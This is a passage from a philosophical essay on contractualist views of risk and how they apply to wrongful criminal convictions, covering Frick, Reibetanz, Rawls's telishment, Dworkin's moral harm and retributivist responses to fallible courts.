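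Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, finds this sort of argument persuasive but not decisive. Once the vaccinations are over, everyone will see that the vaccine was against the interests of the children who died, and their actual interests may matter more than what anyone expected. Dworkin's distinction between antecedent and actual interests raises the same doubt.

The ex ante view also has to avoid permitting too much. Scanlon first rejected it because of rules such as one that lets hospitals choose a few people by lottery and force them to undergo painful, dangerous experiments, which lead to discoveries that save many lives. Before the lottery, the rule improves everyone's prospects. Pogge's law against drunk drivers has the same structure.

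Frick replies with what he calls a decomposition test. If a procedure consists of several voluntary actions, each action must be justifiable to every person when it is performed. The experiments pass this test on the day of the lottery, but they fail it when the doctors strap down the woman selected, because by then she has nothing to gain. The unreliable vaccine passes at every stage, because each child still has excellent odds when the nurse gives the injection.

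The test fits a common judgement about ambulances, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Frances Kamm. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed. Far fewer would support a rule forbidding a driver to brake for a pedestrian he can see, even if braking would kill the five patients in the back. At that moment the pedestrian no longer has good odds unless the driver brakes, but the patients don't have good odds if he does, so Frick would need something besides a comparison of prospects to explain why the driver should stop.

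### The case for judging by the outcome

Sophia Reibetanz, who defends the ex post view, describes a village just after a war. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. Only you can find and remove it, but you would catch pneumonia. Whoever hits the mine will suffer ten times as much harm as the pneumonia would do you. If the pneumonia counts as a harm of 1, each labourer has a 1 per cent chance of a harm of 10, which is an expected harm of 0.1. Because 0.1 is less than 1, the ex ante view permits you to leave the mine in place.

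Yet you know that one of the labourers will suffer the injury. If you learned which one, you would plainly have to go, and Reibetanz thinks it is irrelevant that you do not know his name. This is hard to deny, and Frick's appeal to Clara does not help here, because everyone who runs the risk in the vaccine case also benefits, while in the village only you benefit if you stay at home.

Rüger presses the point about names by changing the selective vaccine case. Officials have tested all million children and found exactly 1,000 for whom the vaccine will not work, but the computer fails and they lose the names. As far as anyone knows, each child now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being doomed. On the ex ante view, the officials may use the vaccine only after the records are lost. Frick accepts a similar result. He would allow the vaccine if a test to identify the doomed children were very expensive,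 because there are justifiable limits on how much officials must spend to find out about one child.

Rüger's next case shows how the ex ante view can make the choice depend on how many people are on each side. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the one ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 heavy ones, where flying glass will slightly but permanently disfigure the people inside. Disfigurement lowers a person's lifetime welfare from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to save her. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Each hostage then has an expected welfare of 9.52 if the villain shoots at the heavy boxes and 9.62 if he shoots at the ordinary one, so on the ex ante view you should let the person in the ordinary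 box die.

The result depends on how many hostages there are. With *n* people in heavy boxes, each hostage's expected loss is 10/(*n* + 1) if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 0.5*n*/(*n* + 1) if he shoots at the others. The ordinary box is the better target when *n* is more than 20. So on the ex ante view, you should save its occupant if there are 19 other hostages and let her die if there are 21, though nobody's possible injuries have changed. A utilitarian would switch at the same number, because whenever everyone has the same chances, each person's expected loss is the total loss divided by the number of people. In those cases, the right choice on the ex ante view is whichever minimises the total.

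Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating", and every hostage would indeed ask for the same choice. Rüger concedes that he partly assumes what he wants to prove, since someone who cares only about prospects will not find the result disturbing. Still, contractualists presented their theory as an alternative to adding up minor injuries until they outweigh a life. A version that gives the same answer as adding them up whenever nobody knows who the victim will be is much less of an alternative.

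When people know who the victim is, the ex ante view has the opposite fault and gives that person's complaint too much weight. In another of Frick's cases, a miner called Gareth is trapped underground and will die without an expensive rescue. The money could instead lower the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, saving two lives on average. The ex ante view favours the rescue, because Gareth faces nearly certain death and each of the others can complain only about 2 percentage points of added risk. But it would also favour the rescue if there were a million other miners, of whom 20,000 would die as a result. In a more extreme case from Francis, the ex ante view favours saving a man's left hand over preventing a trillion deaths in a lottery, which Francis regards as a refutation of the view.

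Frick agrees that the view goes too far here. He suggests that complaints are only one part of morality, and that people's general welfare can sometimes override them. Rüger answers that defenders of the ex post view could say the same, and choose the unreliable vaccine because paralysing a million legs would be a terrible loss overall. Francis adds that the appeal to welfare would need its own limits, or else enough headaches would outweigh a death. If someone could work out those limits, it is unclear why complaints would still be needed.

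### Attempts at a middle way

Suikkanen judges policies by their outcomes but lets people object to the risks they lived under as well as to the harms they suffered. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith, Smith can object to the risk even if the gun does not fire, and to both the risk and the harm if it does. In the vaccine case, a child with a paralysed leg can object to the injury and to having lived under a rule that made it certain, while a child who dies can object to her death and to having faced a 0.1 per cent risk of it. Suikkanen suggests that the paralysed child's two complaints may together be stronger, which would make the unreliable vaccine permissible after all.

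Which vaccine gives rise to the stronger complaint depends on how much weight the risks receive. Suppose a risk is as serious as the harm multiplied by its probability, and complaints about risk count *w* times as much as complaints about harm. The partial vaccine then gives rise to a complaint of 2 + 2*w*, and the unreliable one to a complaint of 10 + 0.01*w*. The complaint against the unreliable vaccine is weaker if *w* is at least a little over 4. To permit the vaccine against three weeks in bed, *w* would have to be about 700, even if a day in bed is as bad as a day of life lost. At that weight, Smith's complaint about surviving Russian roulette would be more than a hundred times as strong as a complaint about being killed.

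Suikkanen could reply that principles cover many cases at once. People who refused every vaccine with a rare fatal side effect would suffer many illnesses in a lifetime, some of them fatal. This reply helps, but the justification then depends mostly on the deaths that refusing vaccines would cause. He also says that for any plausible set of judgements about such cases, some version of his view will match it. He counts this as a strength, but it also means that we can't use the view to work out which judgements are right.

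Steuwer keeps the ex ante view but changes the kind of probability that matters. In his first case, a comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to the United States, and officials can stop it in one of two ways. In the first, a Florida man, Bob Johnson, would lose his leg. The second would release dust over California, killing the one Californian in forty million who has a particular genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that person is, but they already exist, and the dust is certain to kill them. Steuwer therefore gives them a complaint against certain death, which outweighs Johnson's complaint against losing his leg.

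In his second case, a giant roulette wheel in the sky will select the Californian who dies at random, and nobody's death is certain before it spins. Each Californian has a complaint against a risk of 1 in 40 million, and Steuwer would let the wheel spin. A third case, in which a separate gun has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing each Californian, is a problem for the ex post view. At least one death is 63 per cent likely but not guaranteed, so a theorist who counts a death in full only when it is guaranteed has to treat the guns quite differently from the wheel. Steuwer thinks a guarantee of harm cannot matter that much, since one could remove the guarantee from a coin toss by pointing out that the coin might land on its edge.

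Steuwer's view explains why losing the records should make no difference to the selective vaccine, but it has awkward results for real vaccines. On this view, giving the invented vaccine is wrong if the ten people it kills already have an undetected genetic weakness, but permissible if their deaths depend on truly random events in the body. Officials would usually have no idea which is true. Rüger also doubts that such objective chances exist, and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it needs them.

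Francis partly gives up the ban on adding complaints together. He starts from the view that enough lost limbs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. He then asks whether to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will die or to save a hundred Texans from certain death. If each New Yorker's tiny risk counted as a tiny harm, it would be as irrelevant as a headache. Francis argues that even a tiny risk of death is always relevant when it competes with death. The New Yorkers' claims are weak, but they add up to 800 expected deaths, so he would save them. This avoids the absurd result about the trillion lives, but it also means that a large number of much weaker complaints can outweigh one person's complaint, provided that the weaker complaints concern something grave enough.

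Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, asks instead whether two options with the same expected loss must be equally easy to justify. Suppose you must choose between Gun and Box. In Gun, you point a revolver at a person and pull the trigger once, with a bullet in one of the six chambers. In Box, you destroy an opaque box that has a one-sixth chance of containing a person. Each has an expected loss of one-sixth of a life, so it seems that you could choose either.

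Zameska argues that you should destroy the box, because you could justify doing so whether or not someone is inside. Contractualists care about justifying their actions to actual people, and an imagined person has no objections. If someone is inside, you are choosing between two people with equal complaints, so you could justify either option. If the box is empty, you could justify destroying it but not firing the gun, which would endanger a real person without sparing anyone.

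If there is a person in the box, she has reason to be dissatisfied with this ingenious argument. She is as real as the person facing the gun, and she loses only because nobody can be sure she is there. Reibetanz's point about the labourer's name seems to apply to her too. Zameska's conclusion also covers only choices that are otherwise equal, so it does not show how much extra expected harm one should accept to avoid endangering someone who certainly exists.

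### The defendant in the dock

Frick's test was meant to rule out forced experiments while permitting vaccines. Criminal trials resemble vaccines when legislators adopt the rules of evidence, because every citizen gains safety in exchange for a small risk of false conviction. But once Joan is on trial, her position is closer to that of a subject in a forced experiment. She has nothing to gain from a guilty verdict, and she can't refuse it the way a patient might refuse a vaccine.

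In the experiments, the doctors know they are harming someone who has done nothing to deserve it, whereas the jurors have good reason to think that Joan is a robber. Frick measures risks by what people know, so the jurors can discount her complaint by the probability that she is guilty, but it is still much stronger than anyone else's. Suppose the jury is 99 per cent sure. Joan has a 1 per cent chance of suffering six undeserved years in prison, which is equivalent to about 22 days. If she is guilty and the jury acquits her, perhaps there is a 10 per cent chance that she will maim one of the town's 100,000 residents, so each resident's risk is one in a million. If being maimed is as bad as six years in prison, that risk is equivalent to about three minutes in prison. The ex ante view therefore favours Joan for the same reason it favours Gareth.

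Frick could reply that Scanlon tests principles rather than single verdicts. If no jury could convict while any doubt remained, there would be no courts, and everyone would face a serious risk of violence. Without courts, each resident of the invented town where they reduced the number of murders from 5,000 to 500 would face an extra 4.5 per cent risk of murder. That gives residents a stronger complaint than a defendant has about a 1 per cent risk of undeserved prison. So the test permits juries to convict on fallible evidence, as long as the alternative is never to convict.

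The ex ante view does not permit courts to use their present standard of proof, at least on the figures used earlier. Juries convicted 180 more guilty people and 4 more innocent ones in every 1,000 trials under the looser standard A than under the stricter standard B. A defendant whom a jury would convict only under standard A therefore has a 4 in 184, or 2.2 per cent, chance of being innocent. If the town holds 1,000 such trials in a resident's lifetime, and a tenth of the 180 robbers freed under standard B go on to maim someone, there will be 18 victims, and each resident's risk will be 0.018 per cent. The defendant's risk is more than a hundred times as great, so the ex ante view favours standard B. For the same reason, it would favour a still stricter standard, until juries convicted so rarely that residents' risks became comparable with defendants'.

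The ex post view, which ruled out the vaccine, more readily supports conviction. It counts the full injury to anyone maimed by a freed robber, and by assumption that injury is as bad as Joan's imprisonment. Since the complaints on both sides are equally strong, Scanlon's tie-breaker favours the larger group, the 18 victims of crime over the 4 innocent prisoners. Francis's view also supports standard A, because the residents' small risks are risks of grave harm and therefore add up. People who want to defend existing courts on contractualist grounds may do better with one of these views than with Frick's, although the ex ante view seemed more favourable to risky policies. But both views depend on how many people are affected, so Joan can fairly ask how much better they are than Harsanyi's average.

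Zameska's argument gives her some support. The defendant certainly exists, while a freed robber might have no victim. This difference would be a reason to acquit if conviction and acquittal carried the same expected harm. It is not enough to justify choosing standard B in the example, where the expected harms are far from equal.

Steuwer's view supports Joan more strongly. Her innocence, like the Californian's genes, is already a fact before the trial, and the jurors are uncertain only because they do not know it. She is the innocent person against whom the evidence is convincing, so her complaint has the full weight of six undeserved years. It may not yet be determined who a freed robber's future victim would be, so that person can object only to a small risk. On this view, it was wrong to convict Joan, though no juror could have known it, which is close to what many people believe about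 her case. But any court that tries enough people will try someone like her, so legislators who accepted the view would have trouble permitting convictions at all.

Frick's test, which depends on what officials know, is easier to follow. It also still applies after the verdict, because keeping someone in prison is a new voluntary act each day. The guards may hold Joan while the evidence against her is strong, but not after the other woman confesses, even if the state later compensates her. Frick excuses ignorance only when finding out would be too burdensome, so officials must also look for mistakes they could easily discover. In Virginia, swabs that could have cleared some prisoners lay in the files for decades. Once a laboratory could test them at a reasonable price, the state could no longer justify holding those prisoners by saying that nobody knew they were innocent.

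## Why a mistaken conviction may differ from framing an innocent person

In the earlier example, juries using the looser standard of proof convict 180 more guilty people and 4 more innocent people in every 1,000 trials than juries using the stricter one. Suppose the police could instead catch 180 robbers by framing 4 people they knew to be innocent, because the robbers would think the hunt was over and grow careless. Hardly anyone would allow this, yet the numbers are the same, and under either plan the state knows beforehand that it will imprison about four people for crimes they did not commit. If the state may adopt the looser standard but may not frame anyone, something other than the numbers must explain why.

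Smith's *Against Legal Probabilism* has an epigraph from the English lawyer Thomas Starkie, who wrote in 1824 that accepting any finite probability as proof of guilt means asserting that "an innocent man should be sacrificed for the sake of punishing the rest". He thought this contrary to reason and justice. But evidence never makes guilt more than probable, so a state that followed Starkie strictly would have to stop convicting people.

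Tomlin (2017), in *Innocence Lost*, lists four ways in which an innocent person may end up in prison. Officials may make an honest mistake, which Tomlin thinks will happen under any system. They may knowingly punish an innocent person because it will do some good. Someone may deceive an honest court into convicting her. Or officials may suspect her and not much care whether they are right. Indifferent officials frame nobody, but their victims still have a serious complaint. So any excuse for honest mistakes must depend on how much care officials take as well as on what they know.

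Tomlin also doubts that it is always wrong to punish someone known to be innocent. In his example, terrorists who hate a woman called Ruth threaten a massacre unless the government imprisons her for a month. Perhaps it would be permissible to imprison her. If so, the question is why it takes the threat of a massacre to justify punishing Ruth, when courts accept mistaken convictions for the sake of ordinary public safety and sometimes just to save money.

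### Telishment

Rawls (1955) offered an explanation in *Two Concepts of Rules*, when he was defending utilitarianism and had not yet published his own theory of justice. He was answering an objection from the philosopher E. F. Carritt. Carritt said that a utilitarian should be willing to hang an innocent man if a cruel crime is spreading, the police cannot catch the criminals, and everyone will believe the man is guilty.

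Rawls replies that Carritt has confused the reasons for having a practice with the reasons for an action within it. If a boy asks why J is in jail, his father says that J robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, his father talks about keeping everyone safe. A judge deciding J's case looks back at what he did, while a legislator considers the future effects of having a penal system. Nobody has given the judge the power to hang innocent people for the public good, so a utilitarian who favors hanging Carritt's man must propose an institution with that power.

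Rawls imagines an institution he calls "telishment", in which senior judges may have an innocent person tried and condemned if they think society will benefit. They must first consult the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of the legislature, and they may act only during a wave of similar crimes. Rawls expects this to go badly, partly because the officials' work depends on deception, which makes it hard to see who could check them. People would not know whether to feel sorry for a convict, and they would wonder whether they might be next. Rawls also compares punishment to a price system, because known penalties give people a reason to avoid crimes, and a system that also penalised people at random would lose much of its point.

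These are good reasons not to set up telishment, but they make the wrong of framing depend on how well the institution would run. Rawls says only that a utilitarian justification for telishment is most unlikely. His worries also apply, in a milder form, to ordinary courts. Where one conviction in twenty is false, people have some reason to wonder whether a given prisoner is guilty and whether they could be wrongly convicted themselves. On this account, fallible courts differ from telishment mainly because they do more good than harm.

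Many philosophers have nevertheless kept Rawls's division of labour. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated the question of why a society should punish from that of whom it should punish. More recently, Matthew Altman has argued that legislatures are better placed to assess the effects of policies and courts to assess the guilt of individuals, so each should concentrate on what it can better assess. In these mixed theories, legislators reason from consequences, but judges and juries may punish only the guilty.

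Byas, in *Two-Tiered Mixed Theories of Punishment Are Not Safe from the Angry Mob*, argues that mixed theories merely move the problem from the courtroom to the legislature. The title refers to Philippa Foot's case of a judge who can prevent a deadly riot only by framing someone. Mixed theories forbid the judge to do it. But suppose that vigilantes are about to attack people for blasphemy, the police cannot stop them, and they will stay at home if the legislature makes blasphemy a crime, punishable mostly by fines. A legislator who considers only consequences should pass this unjust law, and judges will then have to fine people who have harmed nobody. The reply that giving in would encourage further threats protects the mixed theory no better than a simple utilitarian theory, since a utilitarian judge could say the same about Foot's rioters.

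Byas's cases are far-fetched, but legislators face an everyday version of them whenever they choose rules of evidence. If only consequences matter to them, they can adopt rules under which juries convict many more innocent people, as long as the benefits are large enough, and no judge would have to convict anyone she knew to be innocent. Defenders of mixed theories could require legislators to respect innocence too, but then they would have to say how many foreseeable mistakes legislators can accept while still respecting it.

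### Bare harm and moral harm

Dworkin (1985), in *A Matter of Principle*, attacks this combination of strict judges and calculating legislators. He imagines a "cost-efficient society" that absolutely forbids officials to convict anyone they know to be innocent, but chooses its trial rules by comparing how much people would suffer if juries convicted them by mistake with the benefits to everyone else. The society adopts any rule that saves enough money.

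Framing someone involves a lie, and a society could forbid lies while tolerating honest mistakes without contradicting itself logically. Dworkin still thinks this arrangement is morally inconsistent, and he distinguishes two kinds of harm to show why. Bare harm is the suffering, frustration or loss of liberty that a punishment causes, whether or not the person deserves it. Moral harm is the further injury of suffering it unjustly. Joan's anger at the verdict is part of her bare harm. Her moral harm does not depend on how she feels, and she would have suffered it even if enough questioning had convinced her that she robbed the pharmacy.

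The harm a person suffers and the injustice done to him can differ greatly in size. If a state executes a sick old man for a treason he did not commit, he may lose only a few painful weeks of life, but the injustice is enormous. Dworkin also gives the example of people who learn that a man executed decades ago was innocent. They now think that something worse happened, even though he suffered no more than they had supposed.

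Some people will doubt that injustice is an extra harm. They would say Joan suffered four years' worth of harm, and that "unjust" describes this harm without adding to it. Dworkin replies that they must still think it worse when an innocent person goes to prison than when a guilty one does. They can call this difference a harm to the world instead of to Joan, and his argument will work in much the same way.

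The cost-efficient society would refuse to frame an innocent person even if doing so increased total welfare in the long run. That refusal makes sense only if unjust punishment is bad in some way beyond the suffering it causes. But when the society chooses its trial rules, it counts only suffering and other ordinary costs. To be consistent, its members would have to believe that framing an innocent person does great moral harm and that convicting her by mistake does none, which Dworkin finds very implausible.

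A utilitarian might defend the cost-efficient society by saying that its ban on framing produces the most welfare in the long run, which would explain the ban without the idea of moral harm. Dworkin suspects that utilitarians have no direct evidence for this and infer it from their conviction that framing is wrong. His suspicion is a little unfair to Rawls, who at least describes how telishment would go wrong. But the defence doesn't fit this society anyway, because its members think that framing would be wrong even if it worked.

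Punishing an innocent person can still deter crime. For the four years before the other woman confessed, Joan's sentence probably deterred other robbers as well as a correct one would have. An ordinary calculation therefore can't account for the injustice just by treating her suffering as useless.

### Fair play and the coin toss

Dworkin argues that mistaken convictions do moral harm, but he has to avoid concluding that they are as bad as framing. He asks whether anyone would frame a person for armed robbery to prevent a hundred armed robberies. If not, and if mistakes were as bad as framing, preventing a hundred robberies could not justify a trial rule that led to even one more false conviction. Saving money could not justify such a rule either. If juries of 25 were slightly more accurate than juries of 12, the state would have to pay for the larger juries before it spent anything on improving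 roads.

Dworkin's answer relies on two principles of fair play in government. The first, a principle of equality, is that no political decision may deliberately expose one citizen to a much greater risk of moral harm than another. A petrol tax may still cost some people more than others, because the extra cost is only bare harm. The second, which concerns enforcement, is that once a government has openly adopted a rule that is fair to everyone, applying it to a particular person is not a fresh decision that has to affect everyone equally.

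Dworkin supposes that when legislators adopt a rule of evidence, all citizens are equally likely to face a false charge and equally likely to gain from the money or safety that the rule provides. When a court later applies the rule to Joan, she runs a risk that her neighbours do not, but the court is only carrying out a decision that was fair to her. Officials who frame her make a new decision to harm her in particular. They cannot claim to be applying a public rule, because framing would not work if everyone knew whom the rule targeted.

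Frick would reject the principle about enforcement. On his test, the guard who locks Joan's cell each night performs a new voluntary act and must be able to justify it to her at that time. Dworkin thinks it is enough that the rules were fair when the state adopted them. Frick introduced his test to rule out forced medical experiments on people chosen by lottery, and similar cases are a problem for Dworkin's principles. Suppose voters openly approve a law under which a computer secretly picks one citizen a year, and officials frame that citizen for the worst unsolved crime. The law is public, everyone runs the same risk, and the officials merely apply it. Dworkin says that framing someone fails to treat her as an equal even if officials choose her by lot, but his reason was that framing cannot follow from a public rule, and here it does. A better explanation is one he gives earlier, that framing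 is a lie about the victim, whereas the jurors who condemned Joan believed what they said.

Dworkin supports the principle about enforcement by comparing it to the fairness of abiding by a coin toss when both parties reasonably agreed to toss. But Joan made no such agreement, and Dworkin himself had argued that imaginary agreements do not bind people. Elections do not count as her agreement either, since she may have voted against the legislators who wrote the rules or been too young to vote.

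Perhaps a coin toss can be fair even if nobody agreed to it. If two unconscious patients need the only ventilator and a doctor tosses a coin, the loser's family can hardly say that the doctor wronged him, because both patients had an equal claim and she could not save both. Trial rules are similar in that somebody has to bear a risk, whether defendants or the victims of crime. If everyone's chances are the same beforehand, nobody can complain of being singled out. This is a better defence of Dworkin's principle than the one he gives, though it requires everyone to face an equal risk, which he admits is never quite the case.

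But a coin toss decides who gets the ventilator because neither patient has a better claim to it. A trial is meant to establish who committed a crime, and Joan had a much better claim to go free than the robber did. Her conviction is more like a referee misreading the coin. The players may have to accept his decision so that the match can start, but the team that called correctly has still lost something it was entitled to. Dworkin seems to accept this, because he says that a mistaken conviction does some moral harm even under fair rules. So his principles can explain why the court still treated Joan as an equal, but they don't show that her conviction was merely bad luck.

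### How accurate a trial must be

Dworkin concludes that defendants have a right to procedures that give the risk of moral harm its correct importance, but not to the most accurate trial possible. A state violates this right if it decides cases by tossing a coin, shuts the defendant out of the courtroom, denies her a lawyer, or chooses its rules as the cost-efficient society does. In less extreme cases, reasonable people disagree about what the correct importance is. Dworkin would usually let a majority decide, because if people face roughly equal risks, the decision favors no one's interests over another's.

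Defendants also have a right to consistency. Legislators and judges must give avoiding moral harm the same importance in each defendant's case as they have given it in the law as a whole. Joan's lawyer might point out that English law does not let a court convict someone of perjury solely on one witness's testimony that a statement was false, and ask why someone accused of robbery shouldn't have the same protection. The prosecutor could answer that witnesses would be afraid to testify without the perjury rule, whereas robbery often has only one witness and a similar rule would make it hard to punish. That answer may or may not be good enough, but Joan's lawyer can make the argument without first working out how bad a false conviction is.

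Dworkin thinks the jury of twelve is largely an accident, and that the law might have been much the same with ten or fourteen jurors. Yet he would say that cutting the number to six in serious cases violates defendants' rights, because it would weaken a protection long central to trials. Consistency can also require reform, but one has to consider the rules together. A state that gives poor defendants no money for research may compensate by demanding more proof from the prosecutor. But it cannot excuse a rule that is unfair to one defendant by pointing out that other rules are too generous to someone else.

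Both rights also apply in civil cases. Dworkin discusses a case in which an anonymous informer falsely told a British children's charity that a woman had been cruel to her children. She sued to find out the informer's name, and the House of Lords refused because people might stop reporting abuse if the charity could not keep their names secret. Dworkin thinks the judges had to decide whether she was entitled to the name, given how much accuracy the civil law allows other people in her position, even though the decision looks like a simple calculation of public benefit.

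Either right can override a gain in general welfare, but only up to a minimum level of protection. In the earlier example, better investigation would have cost £250,000 for each false conviction it prevented. On Dworkin's view, defendants could demand this spending if the state already spent as much to prevent comparable injustices elsewhere, but not merely because it would make their trials more accurate.

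Dworkin's position is a reasonable one between demanding perfect trials and leaving everything to cost and benefit, but it is less definite than it first appears. In a country whose courts had always convicted people on flimsy evidence, a defendant would gain little by appealing to consistency. She would have to rely on the correct importance of moral harm, and Dworkin doesn't say how to calculate that, or how much worse framing is than a mistake. He tells legislators that four false convictions count for more than the suffering they cause, but not whether 180 correct convictions can justify them.

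### Whether retributivists can support fallible courts

Retributivists give innocence even more weight than Dworkin does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) divides them into two groups. Positive retributivists think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that this is itself a reason to punish them. Negative retributivists justify punishment by its benefits, such as deterrence, but allow the state to punish only wrongdoers. Both groups have long criticised utilitarians for being willing to punish an innocent person when it would do enough good.

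In 1980, the philosopher George Schedler turned retributivists' criticism of utilitarianism against them. Every system of legal punishment foreseeably punishes some innocent people. A retributivist who supports such a system therefore accepts their suffering in order to give the guilty what they deserve or to make other people safer. This looks like the trade that retributivists criticize utilitarians for accepting. Schedler concluded that retributivists cannot support legal punishment.

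Retributivists usually reply that their rule forbids punishing innocent people intentionally, and that a well-run court's mistakes are foreseen but not intended. Kolber gives an example from war in which one pilot bombs an ammunition store knowing that two civilians nearby will die, and another bombs a site in order to kill two civilians and damage the enemy's morale. Many people would excuse only the first pilot. Consequentialists generally regard the deaths as equally bad in both cases.

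But the court was aiming at Joan, so she is less like the civilians near the ammunition store than like a worker in a shoe factory that a pilot bombs because he has good evidence that it makes weapons. If anything excuses the pilot, it is his evidence. The distinction between intending and foreseeing harm fits legislators better. They would be delighted if their courts never convicted an innocent person, whereas officials who frame someone need a victim for their plan to work. Still, just as it is wrong for a pilot to flatten a village to destroy one lorry, legislators may be wrong to accept so many mistaken convictions, even if they don't want any.

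The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a mistaken conviction wrongs the innocent person, but holds that officials act permissibly if they meet the right standard of proof. Tomlin's paper suggests how a permissible act can wrong someone. A guilty person has forfeited her right against punishment, but an innocent person still has it, and an official who punishes her infringes it even when the punishment is justified. This describes Joan's judge well, but it is less help to the legislators, who have to decide which standard of proof is right while knowing that people will suffer under any standard they choose.

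In *What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?*, Atiq, a negative retributivist, thinks the absolute rule forbids officials to punish someone when they know or intend that she does not deserve it, but does not forbid them to risk doing so. The obvious objection is that officials who take enough of these risks will know they have punished someone who did not deserve it. If they are only 50 per cent sure that each prisoner deserves punishment, and the cases are independent, then after punishing five people they can be 97 per cent sure that at least one did not deserve it. Greater confidence only delays the problem. If they are 95 per cent sure about each prisoner, they can be more than 99 per cent sure that at least one did not deserve it after punishing a hundred.

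Atiq answers, following Frick, that knowing someone will suffer undeservedly is different from knowing who will. If officials have identified a person as innocent, no benefit can justify punishing her. Undeserved harm to people nobody can identify is a serious reason against a policy, but legislators may weigh it against other things, including harm to future victims of crime.

Kolber posed a puzzle to Atiq about a policy that would save a million lives a year but cause exactly 100 more innocent people to spend their lives in prison. A retributivist is about to approve it when an official offers to tell her the 100 names. She has to cover her ears, because once she knows who they are she can no longer approve. Atiq agrees that this would be absurd. But he says that in Kolber's case the information exists and she is refusing to hear it, while in ordinary criminal justice nobody has the names.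 He admits that it is hard to say when people are responsible for their own ignorance.

This reply may not excuse a state that could learn some of the names by testing old evidence but doesn't. Atiq's argument also fits false convictions less well than the cases he mainly has in mind, which involve doubts about whether anyone has free will. In those cases, he points out, a wrongdoer is as uncertain as everyone else about whether he deserves his punishment, so the wrongdoer can object only to the risk that he doesn't. But Joan knows she is innocent, because she was at home on the evening of the robbery, and Atiq's test is whether the punishment would be defensible from her point of view.

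*Making Punishment Safe* (2023) makes a different demand on retributivists. The state may punish even a guilty person only if it would also have accused the right person in all nearby possible worlds, meaning situations only slightly different from the actual one. Suppose the police had put the real robber in the identity parade, and the pharmacist had picked her out. The conviction would have been correct, but partly by luck, because the same witness could easily have chosen Joan. Under this condition, the evidence against Joan is flawed for a reason that does not depend on her innocence. The condition would also prevent the state from punishing many robbers whom a single witness had correctly identified.

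### Doubt about punishment itself

If the risk of punishing people who do not deserve it matters so much, it may be a reason not to punish anyone. Kolber observes that a false conviction is only one way for retributivists to make this mistake. Before punishing anyone, they have to believe that people have free will, that suffering is a fitting response to wrongdoing, that officials can find out what a person deserves, and that the state may impose it. In each case they also have to believe that the defendant did what the prosecutor alleges, that it was wrong, that the police and courts behaved well enough, that the costs are not excessive, and that the sentence fits the crime.

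Kolber asks how confident they can be that all nine beliefs are true. If each is as likely as the others, given that the earlier ones hold, one can multiply:

| Confidence in each belief | Confidence in all nine |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 99.5 per cent | 96 per cent |

A retributivist who convicts only when she is 95 per cent sure of guilt would therefore need to be about 99.5 per cent sure of each belief, including the belief in free will, which philosophers have disputed for centuries. Kolber sees no good reason for her to accept less certainty. If nobody has free will, a murderer deserves retributive punishment no more than Joan does.

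*Humility, Not Doubt*, a reply to Kolber, gives more credit to the reasons behind these beliefs. It explains that retributivists defend the belief that wrongdoers should suffer by showing how it fits their other firm beliefs, such as that it is unfair to gain an advantage by breaking rules that others keep. This may justify more confidence that wrongdoers should suffer, but it does little to support the other eight beliefs.

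Atiq challenges Kolber's use of the standard of proof. Jurors have to be nearly certain that the defendant pulled the trigger, but nobody asks them about free will. Some reasons for a high standard apply only to the facts of the crime. To deter murder, for example, the state has to punish murderers in particular, and it can do this without settling whether anyone has free will. Kolber thinks a pure retributivist cannot use this reason, since it appeals to consequences. But a negative retributivist like Atiq can use it.

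Kolber treats abolition as one possible response, though he thinks consequentialists can avoid it more easily. They also have many doubts, especially about whether punishment deters, but these doubts apply to both choices, since punishing may harm someone for nothing and not punishing may leave someone else unprotected.

In *Against Legal Punishment*, Hanna takes the abolitionist view that punishing anyone is wrong, because officials can never meet the standard of proof it requires. He argues that before punishing someone, they must show beyond reasonable doubt that the punishment meets all the necessary conditions, such as that the person acted freely, wrongly and culpably. Each condition may be hard to doubt on its own, but six claims that are each 99 per cent likely are only 94 per cent likely to all be true. Some of the conditions also depend on philosophical claims that nobody can prove.

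Hanna justifies the standard with the usual argument for it at trials, that wrongful punishment is much worse than a wrongful failure to punish. That is plausible for a single defendant, because acquitting one guilty person usually does limited harm, but giving up punishment does much more. In the invented town, murders rose from 500 to 5,000 without courts. Suppose the courts there imprison 2,000 people, and there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody deserves punishment. The expected number of undeserved prison terms is then about 740, against 4,500 extra murders. On the earlier figures, where a murder reduces welfare by 100 units and a false imprisonment by 40, the expected losses are 29,600 from undeserved prison and 450,000 from the extra murders. Multiplying the loss from undeserved prison by ten to allow for moral harm raises it to only 296,000.

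Abolitionists can answer that a society could protect people by other means. Hanna mentions doubts that punishment is the only way to deter crime, and Atiq would prefer a humane quarantine to harsh sentences. These alternatives might be better for the guilty, and perhaps for prisoners in general. But a state that detained dangerous people instead of punishing them would still have to decide who they were. The pharmacist would have picked out Joan just as confidently, and she would still have lost her liberty. The system would not have condemned her, but it might not have given her a release date either.

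## When errors fall unevenly

Arguments from advance agreement assume that anyone could have been in Joan's place. Rawls's parties accept a small risk of false conviction because they might turn out to be anyone, and Dworkin's principle of equality rules out deliberately unequal risks of moral harm. According to the argument from fair play, people who benefit from others' obedience should obey in turn. This argument depends on a similar assumption, because people who bear most of the burdens and get few of the benefits owe the others much less.

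Suppose false convictions fall unevenly in the invented town of 100,000, where courts reduced murders from 5,000 to 500 and put 20 innocent people in prison. Murder is equally common in every district, but 15 of the 20 innocent prisoners come from an eastern district of 10,000 people. An easterner's risk of false conviction is then 0.15 per cent, 27 times that of other residents. Easterners are still better off with the courts, which reduce their risk of murder by 4.5 percentage points. But they can propose rules that would spread the same number of errors more evenly, and other residents could oppose these rules only by defending their own advantage.

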